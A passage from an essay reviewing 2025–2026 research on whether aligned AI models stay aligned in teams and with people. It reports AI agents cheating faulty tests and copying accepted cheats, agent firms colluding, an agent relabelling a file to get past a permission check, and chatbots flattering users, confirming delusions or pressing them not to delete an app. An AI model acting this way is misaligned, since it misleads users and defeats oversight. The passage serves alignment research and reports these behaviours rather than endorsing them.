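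In defence, Kulveit argues that alignment may need exact definitions more than psychology does. A developer could train a model to make its input "less surprising" by stating that goal in plain English, or by giving a formula for the distance between what the model predicts and what happens. The English version depends on how the model interprets "surprising", which heavy training could distort, while the formula would keep its meaning. He thinks the same applies to describing which changes to an AI's values are fair.

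That is a good reason to want formulas for particular quantities, but not to expect one theory to supply them all. Engineers design aircraft using separate theories of airflow, metal fatigue and human attention. An analyst of the hospital could use voting theory for its committees, game theory for its dealings with the AI's maker and experiments for the triage desk. The difficulty would be keeping the boundaries consistent, so that a nurse who counts as part of the hospital in one model isn't treated as its opponent in another.

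## Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

The technical and system views first make different predictions about composition, or whether a system built from aligned parts is itself aligned. If it is, a developer who aligns one model has also aligned the organisations that people build from copies of it, which would support the technical view. Otherwise, somebody also has to align the way the parts are arranged, which would support the system views. The hospital's votes showed that consistent members can form an inconsistent group, but how often groups of AI agents go wrong has to be measured, and several research teams did so in 2026.

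### One agent or an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with an "AI organisation", a team of agents that have different roles but run on the same model and share a goal. The comparison covers twelve tasks and five models.

Ten of the tasks were set in a consulting firm. In each, a client's request could tempt the firm into conduct that a US federal agency had punished in a real case. One client, a bank, wanted 25% more profit from lending. It mentioned that its most profitable customers, who often refinanced or paid late fees, included lower-income households and certain minority communities. In the organisation, agents with roles such as cost analyst or web-search intern emailed one another in rounds, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received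 a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing the proposal.

AI graders from several developers gave each proposal two scores from 1 to 7. The business score measured how well the proposal served the client. The ethics score used eight questions adapted from Anthropic's behaviour specification for Claude, on matters such as discrimination, privacy and cruelty. Shen and colleagues use "ethics" only to mean adherence to that specification.

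In one attempt at the bank's request, the single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested fairer loans. Its response scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. An organisation proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators, which scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on the ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which single agents made more often and which averaged 6.86. With all refusals removed, the single agent still scored 2.27 points higher.

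AI graders might reward cautious language, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them. The raters ignored each proposal's tone and judged what would happen if a company followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the AI graders' 0.85 and 0.42, but in the same direction. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how much the raters would have disagreed.

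Shen and colleagues scored the other two tasks without graders, by running the finished software on test data. One program recommended 50 news articles and was scored on how many views they attracted and how many were misinformation. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and was scored on cost and missed cases. On both tasks, Opus 4.1 organisations did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one.

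### How the constraint got lost

The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is the division of labour. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. The second is that objections had little effect. Colleagues ignored emails from agents who objected, then stopped writing to them. The other members of an organisation can carry on when one refuses, so a refusal doesn't stop the work as it would with a single agent.

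In one attempt at the news task, an agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked each article by

$$0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}.$$

At a confidence of 0.8, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a ranking score of 0.87, and one with a misinformation score of 0.1 gets 0.31, so the code put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. This looks more like the result of a mistake than of a bad motive. By Christiano's definition, every agent in the team could have been intent-aligned, and readers would still have been recommended mostly misinformation.

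Changing the organisation's size, structure or connections had little effect across 90 variants, but changing the model had a large effect. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 on sepsis. It stayed at 0.142 on the news task because single agents and organisations improved equally. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar gap to Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no gap, but only because its single agents also scored badly. GPT-5-mini's agents often couldn't format their emails correctly.

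The results for Opus 4.5 are good evidence for the technical view, since a better model nearly closed the gap on most of the tasks. A follow-up makes those results look less dependable. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the two software tasks to five Claude models, each working alone or as a manager with eight programmers. They designed the sepsis task so that no program could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445.

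Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the same model alone, which meant missing 16 to 17 more of the 28 patients. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from its model's capability, or even from how the same team behaved on another task.

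### Why review didn't help

Srinivasan and colleagues had agents check each other's work, but no arrangement they tried reliably closed the gap. They gave each programmer a reviewer, had programmers review one another, or had the manager review everything. They tested each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. In the earlier transcripts, Shen and colleagues had seen reviewers run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

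Two other changes worked much better together. The manager wrote a safety document for the whole system before dividing the work, and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, teams came within a few points of single agents for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, whose teams remained eight points short.

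Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams, but only 4 points more among runs that were alike in those three behaviours. This is suggestive, but the AI that classified the behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its classifications. The three behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news task.

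The safety lead ran on the same model as the other agents, so the remedy required no retraining, which supports the system view. But it works only if the model will protect patients from missed sepsis cases once it has information about the whole problem and the authority to act.

### How cheating spreads

An organisation can also change how its members behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, involving 20,111 agents, with each working session counted as one agent. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

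Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Like the cuttermen's pay, the sentence rewarded something the organisation didn't want.

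Cheating then spread through a shared record of the team's work. When the record included a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, so Vaid suggests testing whether removing it from the record would reduce cheating.

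Warnings from honest agents worked best if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had accepted it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This difference is weaker evidence that neighbours cause cheating than the experiments that changed one label, because Vaid controlled only some of the neighbours. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating also depends on the task.

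Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This supports the technical view, because the record that led almost every Luna agent to cheat did not lead a different model to do so. The difference may not be a lasting advantage of one developer, though. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

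### Roles, records and fines

Good intentions may not be enough if agents can't act on them. In a Google DeepMind study described by the technology site tbreak, a group of AI research agents saw the spread of a trick for passing off fake proofs. About 24% of the agents resisted by checking proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to enforce the rules.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing AI agents with a public "governance graph", which sets out who may do what, what others can observe, and what happens to an agent that breaks a rule. This is a form of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules under which self-interested agents produce a good result. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) offers seven broader principles, including making authority open to appeal, keeping reviewers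 independent, and leaving the choice of purposes to people. In a journal for AI agents that do research, for example, an agent's operator might have to earn the right to submit papers by providing adequate reviews.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to the governance graph, compared the graph with having no institution. It simulated a market in which two AI firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The firms could compete in both products or tacitly divide the market, with each mostly making one. The study ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes: no rules, a written ban on collusion, and a system that monitored the market and punished firms. Punishments rose from a warning to fines and then suspension, and firms could regain good standing.

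A penalty deters collusion when

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the chance of punishment, $S$ is what the punishment costs the firm, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns $1,000 and the system punishes it a quarter of the time, the punishment has to cost at least $4,000.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban, and 6% with enforcement. The ban alone had no reliable effect. The average score on a 0-to-4 collusion scale fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with enforcement, and all six combinations of models improved.

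This is strong evidence that penalties changed the firms' behaviour, but weaker evidence that customers benefited. The scale measures how far firms divided the market, which is also what the monitor looked for, and division doesn't always raise prices. In an earlier study of this kind of market by Lin and colleagues, one firm often made about 80 units of a product and the other about 5. That study set the price at 100 minus half the total output, which gives about 57.50. If firms with unit costs of 40 and 50 each chose their most profitable output given the other's, they would make about 47 and 27 units, and the price would be about 63.33, so customers would pay less in the divided market.

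Another experiment found that a written rule can be enough to prevent violations. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had an agent assign work on a confidential file to either a specialist in its own organisation or a better one outside. The agent needed approval to send the file out, unless the file allowed an authorised clean-up first. With no institution, the agent violated this requirement in 12.0% of 384 cases. A brief written rule reduced the rate to 7.0%, and a detailed one reduced it to zero.

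Software that checked the file's original permission blocked attempts in 51 cases and also reduced violations to zero. A simpler check, which relied on the file's current label, allowed 22 violations because agents could relabel the file and then send it. Enforcement depends on the quality of the information it uses, as it did with Boeing's single angle sensor.

The two studies may differ because of how much the agents had to give up to obey. The outside specialist was worth 10 points to the agent, and asking for approval first still gave it 9. The firms in the market had been told to maximise profit, and obeying the ban meant giving some of it up. A clear rule may be enough when an agent loses little by following it, while a rule that conflicts with the agent's main goal may need enforcement. The studies also used different models and tasks, and only one agent made decisions in the file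 experiment, so this explanation needs its own test.

Sanctions can also serve bad norms. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which the rate of cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 once agents could cut ties with those who didn't cooperate. The consulting agents cut ties in much the same way when they stopped emailing colleagues who raised ethical concerns.

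### Where rules run out

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that even well-designed rules leave a loss that only more cooperative agents can remove. Like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, they use the theory of incomplete contracts. They prove that no common mechanism can eliminate the whole loss if a contract can't distinguish all the situations that matter.

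Suppose one agent can help another by giving up 4 units of value. The help is worth 10 units half the time and 1 unit the other half, but only the helper can tell which. A contract can therefore only require help always or never. Always helping produces a net gain of 6 half the time and a net loss of 3 the other half, which averages to a gain of 1.5, while never helping produces nothing. An agent that values the other's benefit half as much as its own will help only when the help is worth 10, which produces an average gain of 3, more than any rule that doesn't use the helper's private knowledge can achieve.

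The argument is sound, but it doesn't explain how to get such agents. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Huang and colleagues made theirs by adding an instruction to maximise the group's welfare, which is much like the written ban that failed in the simulated market. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation, warns that such instructions may not withstand real incentives. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, the same researchers report that recent models consistently choose the selfish option in one-off games where everyone would gain if all cooperated. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withhold help even when they lose nothing by helping and have been told to cooperate, but that tiny incentives change this.

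Cooperative agents also need to care about the people they affect outside their group. Two firms that valued each other's profits as much as their own would act as a monopoly, so caring about each other would make the collusion worse. They would also have to care about their customers.

### Training models for groups

A defender of the technical view can reply that developers have mostly trained models to behave well alone and should now train them to behave well together. Training agents together is feasible, at least when the goal is performance. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that groups of agents trained on a collective reward reasoned more about one another and offered more help as training went on. This is not yet evidence about alignment, because agents that help one another more may also help one another cheat. Redwood Research, discussing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, warns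 that training for teamwork may teach models to comply with their peers' requests and copy their behaviour even when those peers are misaligned.

Developers would therefore have to reward agents for refusing bad requests from colleagues and reporting problems outside their own jobs, as well as for finishing their tasks. Opus 5.5's behaviour in Vaid's experiments shows that a model can resist its peers, but nobody has shown which part of its training caused this.

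These working groups consisted entirely of AIs. The consultants had no careers to protect and no friends outside the firm, and an agent whose colleagues stopped paying attention to it couldn't resign or call a journalist. People might prevent some of these failures and cause others. The results therefore show that alignment can fail to carry over from one AI to a team of AIs, but they don't show how the nurses and software in the imaginary hospital would behave together.

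### An experiment that would settle the point

Törnberg proposes putting matched populations of agents under different rules. To decide between the technical and institutional remedies, researchers would also have to vary the training. They could take copies of one model and train half of them further in teams, with rewards for following the specification as a group. The other half would get the same amount of training alone. Teams of each version would then work under each of two sets of rules. One set would provide only a manager, a division of tasks and a shared record, and the other would add a safety lead, reliable checks and penalties.

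Each version would also work alone, with the same safety instructions and computing budget as the teams. The tasks would have to be new to the models, and people outside the experiment would decide beforehand what counted as harm, so that the score didn't just measure what the monitor punished.

If team training closed the gap between single agents and teams even under the bare rules, the technical view would be right about groups of this kind. If the fuller rules closed it for both versions and team training added nothing, the institutional view would be right. If only the combination worked, developers and the organisations that use their models would have to solve the problem together. Distinguishing a team that behaves safely 80% of the time from one that does so 90% of the time takes about 200 runs of each; Srinivasan and colleagues used roughly 30.

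The researchers should then move the team-trained agents into an organisation with unfamiliar rules and a few colleagues who cheat. If the agents still behave well, they will have learned more than the habits of one well-run team.

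## What happens when people and AI act together

The second question that divides the technical and system views arises when a person joins a team of AIs. On the technical view, someone who uses an aligned model knows what she wants, the model helps her get it, and she steps in when it makes a mistake. This assumes that she makes the pair more competent and that her aims stay her own while she works with the model. If either assumption is wrong, someone also has to design how people and AI work together, however well the developer has trained the model.

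### Better than the person, worse than the best

Researchers call it augmentation when a person working with AI does better than the person would alone, but the pair can still do worse than the AI alone. Synergy is a stricter standard that requires the pair to do better than either would alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools experiments on generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and by October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$). Only 171 results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

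Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations so that researchers can compare a test score with, say, a completion time:

$$g = J\,\frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}, \qquad J = 1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2 - 2) - 1}.$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the averages of the two groups, $s$ is their pooled standard deviation, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their sizes. The factor $J$ corrects a slight overestimate in small samples.

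Suppose 20 nurses sort 100 patients each and get 70 right on average, while 20 other nurses get 75.4 right with an AI's help. If the standard deviation is 10, then $J$ is about 0.98 and $g$ is $0.98 \times 0.54 \approx 0.53$. Now suppose the AI alone gets 79 right, with the same spread over 20 runs. Compared with the AI, the pair scores $0.98 \times (-0.36) \approx -0.35$. The nurses gained 5.4 patients from working with the AI, and the hospital lost 3.6 by not leaving the job to the AI. (The two real averages come from different sets of experiments, so no single study has to look like this.)

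Results vary widely around both averages, and chance explains less than a tenth of that variation, so neither average is a good guide to any particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues checked their agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, and because peer review is slow, many of the models tested were probably out of date by October 2026.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already found the same pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. Pairs beat people alone by 0.64 and lost to the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. The newer analysis found a loss of 0.35, but the difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

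### Knowing when to disagree

The 2024 analysis also found that the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. The pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better, but underperformed the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so the pair's success depended on whether the person knew when to overrule the AI.

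Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was equally accurate on each. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

The pairs could have done much better on the hotel reviews. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right in about 88% of cases ($1 - 0.45 \times 0.27$). A person who always knew which to believe would therefore score 88%, and one who tossed a coin whenever the two disagreed would score 64%. The pairs scored 69%, which is closer to the coin. For the birds, the same calculation gives 95% for perfect choices and 77% for the coin, and people came fairly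 close to 95%. To explain the difference, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

If that is right, better models will make the problem worse, because every improvement moves some tasks from the group where people improve the result to the group where their final say harms it.

One remedy is to divide the work between the person and the AI. Suppose 60 of 100 patients are ordinary cases and 40 are unusual. The AI is right about 95% of the ordinary cases and 60% of the unusual ones, so it gets 81 patients right. The nurse is right about 80% of the ordinary cases and 85% of the unusual ones, so she gets 82 right. If the AI takes the ordinary cases and the nurse takes the unusual ones, they get 91 right. The gain disappears if the AI is better with both kinds, or if nobody can tell beforehand which patients are unusual.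 The woman with the aching jaw was an unusual case that the AI rated as ordinary.

Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether it helped. The 2026 analysis found more synergy where people and AI had separate parts of the task ($p = 0.031$). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because testing ten features that make no difference gives about a 27% chance of at least one result that strong by luck. Vaccaro and colleagues also call this part of their work exploratory.

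### Practice with the answers

Another possibility is that people could learn when to trust the AI but the experiments didn't let them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice, and never found out whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with that kind of feedback.

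Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, the pair outperformed the better partner working alone by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations alone, it did worse by 0.31. Models in which feedback makes a difference here fit the data about 21 times better than models in which it doesn't. This makes sense because an explanation can sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, and people need to find out the results to learn which explanations to distrust.

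None of the studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to, so the studies that gave feedback may also have been better designed in other ways or used easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked further for such differences and the effect stayed in the same direction, but they still want experiments that vary the feedback directly.

The triage nurse would be hard to help in this way. She learns about the heart attack because it happens in her waiting room, but she may not hear about patients who go home and fall ill later, since they may turn up at a different hospital. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback can prevent learning. A hospital could follow up a sample of patients and send the nurse the results, which would cost money but wouldn't require changing the model.

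### What a reviewer is for

Many rules about AI require a person to approve its decisions. Judging by these averages, such a rule makes performance worse wherever the AI does better than the person, but it may still be a good rule. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, with 20 small mistakes that each do 1 unit of harm and one disaster that does 100. A reviewer stops the disaster but introduces 30 new small mistakes. Accuracy falls from 97.9% to 95%, but total harm falls from 120 units to 50.

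But this works only if she recognises the disaster, and the hotel reviews suggest that people are bad at this when the machine is generally better than them. An AI that was trying to deceive her would make the disaster look ordinary. With only one disaster in 1,000 decisions, she would also get little practice at spotting them, unless her employer planted known errors, as airports do with images of fake weapons. If a reviewer approves everything, the organisation gets the AI's performance but no protection from its errors. Anyone who relies on human oversight therefore needs to measure how often reviewers catch serious errors, because average accuracy doesn't show this.

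These experiments also don't measure alignment. If a loan officer sells 20% more loans with an AI, that counts as augmentation even if the extra customers can't repay. Shen and colleagues' AI consultants served their clients' business goals better as a team but broke more of the ethical rules, and a team that included people could do the same. A person and an AI can also perform very well at something the person would not have chosen before using the AI.

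### One and a half million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They studied disempowerment in particular situations, defining a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about the situation are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This can happen even if she keeps all her abilities.

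The paper illustrates the three parts with someone who has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If the AI convinces her that the forest is scrubland, it has distorted her view of reality. If she has the facts right but the AI pressures her into ranking jobs above wildlife, it has distorted her value judgement. If she wants to save the forest but has the AI write her comment to the council and sends one that doesn't reflect her position, her action is distorted.

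A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three kinds, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

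In the severe cases, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, called partners "toxic" after hearing one side, and wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. Usually the user proposed the false belief, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the agreement.

Sometimes the harm was visible in the conversation itself. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most people who had adopted a false belief continued to hold it. In another 0.018%, people had acted on the AI's words in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, and one of them wrote "it wasn't me".

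Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Ratings were better than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those in which people had visibly come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average only when people had acted on the AI's judgement or words and could see that doing so had gone wrong. Training a model on such ratings would therefore discourage responses that lead people to send messages they regret, but reinforce responses that support belief in an imaginary conspiracy.

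Developers don't use raw ratings alone, but the models they use to score answers may have a similar weakness. A scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the disempowering answer when tested on 360 artificial prompts designed to get an AI to take over someone's judgement.

These rates are rough. When people checked a sample of the AI's ratings, more than 95% were within one level of the human rating, but on a four-level scale that counts "severe" and "moderate" as agreement. Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Some cases also go uncounted, because the filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and many people never come back to report a regret. The figures cover only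 one company's product, and a conversation doesn't show what the user did after it ended. Among conversations that users rated, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

### People who feel stronger

People who use AI every day, by contrast, tend to say it has made them more able to shape their own lives. This was the most common report in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025, most of them daily chatbot users. Participants recorded video diaries, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices.

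This feeling explained their use of AI better than the AI's reliability did. An American business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. Ten hours before the meeting, after repeated assurances that the presentation was nearly finished, she had nothing. She kept using the chatbot because she also credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. A medical student said "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place" after he asked AI about investments and got an invented figure.

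The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. One woman had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called the chatbot her "big sister" and said it had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. By contrast, a teacher in Singapore who had plenty of friends used it for lesson plans.

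Sharma and colleagues' classifier might well have flagged that woman's conversations, since she was vulnerable and was taking advice about her partner from an AI that had only her side of the story. She credits those conversations with improving her life. She and the classifier could both be right if the AI helped her leave a bad job but also encouraged her to end a relationship worth keeping. Neither her transcripts nor her interview can settle this. The transcripts leave out her partner and her life afterwards, and she would be unlikely to notice if the AI had changed her standards for a good relationship.

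Each study also has a biased sample. Beacock and colleagues relied on self-reports and recruited keen users, so people who had tried AI and felt worse for it were unlikely to take part. Google paid for their research, and two of the four researchers who studied the Claude conversations worked at Anthropic. But the studies agree that people's approval of an AI is a poor measure of whether it is good for them. Interviewed users forgave serious errors because they felt more capable, and users who rated conversations approved of ones that had misled them. A company therefore can't rely on complaints to learn when its AI is weakening its customers' judgement.

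### When the AI changes the judge

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) called the missing part of the problem "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI with a person's goals while allowing for the fact that the two influence each other. They present it as a companion to sociotechnical alignment. Sociotechnical research examines the markets and institutions around a model and finds conflicts between people, while socioaffective research examines one person's relationship with her AI and finds conflicts within that person.

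Kirk and colleagues describe three of these conflicts. Someone with a job interview on Friday may want the AI to write her answers, though she would be better at interviews next year if it made her practise. She may want its advice without letting it decide what kind of job she wants. And she may enjoy rehearsing with an AI that never gets bored so much that she stops calling the friend who used to help. They also warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses flattery or affection to get longer conversations and better ratings in ways that harm the user's well-being. The AI doesn't have to intend this, because training will produce affection if affection raises ratings. Chatbots from Replika, a company that sells AI companions, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

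*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops developers' usual assumption that people have fixed preferences which the AI should satisfy. In its model, the reward for an action $a$ in situation $s$ is $R_\theta(s, a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's state of mind, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. He would hate the first one and score it at −100. But it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, an AI that adds up Bob's reactions over $H$ steps gets

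$$-100 + 100(H - 1) = 100(H - 2)$$

from converting him. That is positive whenever $H$ is greater than 2, so an AI that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. It is doing exactly what its objective requires, and Bob will be delighted with it.

The obvious fix is to judge everything by what Bob wanted at the start. The AI then wouldn't try to change his views, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one and win him back if he ever had doubts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a problem with each.

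| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to create a person who is easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The AI may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person's as it would have developed without AI | The AI can't help her improve on that path, and may still push her off it |
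| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, with no thought for later | Clickbait wins |
| That of one "correct" self | Somebody has to choose which self is correct |
| Every self she could become, all of whom must do at least as well as without AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Training from human feedback resembles judging a result at the end, because raters compare answers after reading them. They may prefer a flattering answer or one whose weak points are hidden.

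We can't choose between these objectives by mathematics alone, because the same numbers can describe different situations. The numbers in the conspiracy theory example could also describe a child who hates piano practice until she can play, and most people would want her teacher to persist. Telling the two cases apart requires a view about which ways of changing people are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since parents and friends manage, without a theory, to help people whose wishes change.

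If the target is what users want, and the product changes what users want, then engineers are helping to choose the target whether they mean to or not. This is a serious problem for the idea that society can choose a target and leave the rest to engineers. Part of the remedy is still technical, because developers can decide not to train on a judgement that the model has just influenced.

An experiment could test both assumptions about the person at once. Researchers would ask several thousand volunteers what they valued, test their skills, and randomly assign them one of two assistants or none. One assistant would be trained on users' immediate ratings, the other on their opinion of its help three months later. After a year, the researchers would retest everyone's skills without AI, show them their original answers about values, and ask whether they still accepted their reasons for any changes.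 People could be wrong about that as well, so the researchers should also ask friends or relatives. If users of both assistants kept their skills and endorsed their changes as often as people without AI, the worry about aims would look exaggerated, at least for products of that kind.

### Institutions that needed people

A person can keep all her aims and still lose the power to act on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole without any AI trying to seize power. They use "alignment" to mean how well a system, whether an institution or a machine, gives people what they want.

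On their account, two things have kept large institutions fairly well aligned. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people to do the work. The second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI can do the work more cheaply, that influence will weaken, along with much of people's deliberate control.

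For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the total. Most people have money because companies need their work, and that money gives companies a reason to make what people want. A company that insists on human workers and close human supervision may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

Culture has had a similar limit, because a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear along with them. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass to one another would not need surviving humans to carry them. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, as a small early example. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

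States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Suppose a government gets 90 of every 100 in revenue from taxing people's work and 10 from AI companies. Closing some colleges would save 5 but reduce wages, and the tax on them, by a fifth, so the government would lose 18 in revenue. If the proportions were reversed, it would lose only 2, and keeping the colleges open would depend on the government's goodwill or the voters' anger.

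The three systems can't be relied on to correct each other. If a state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which would move the problem from the economy to politics. Companies would also have more money to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions isn't enough.

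### Who would lose power?

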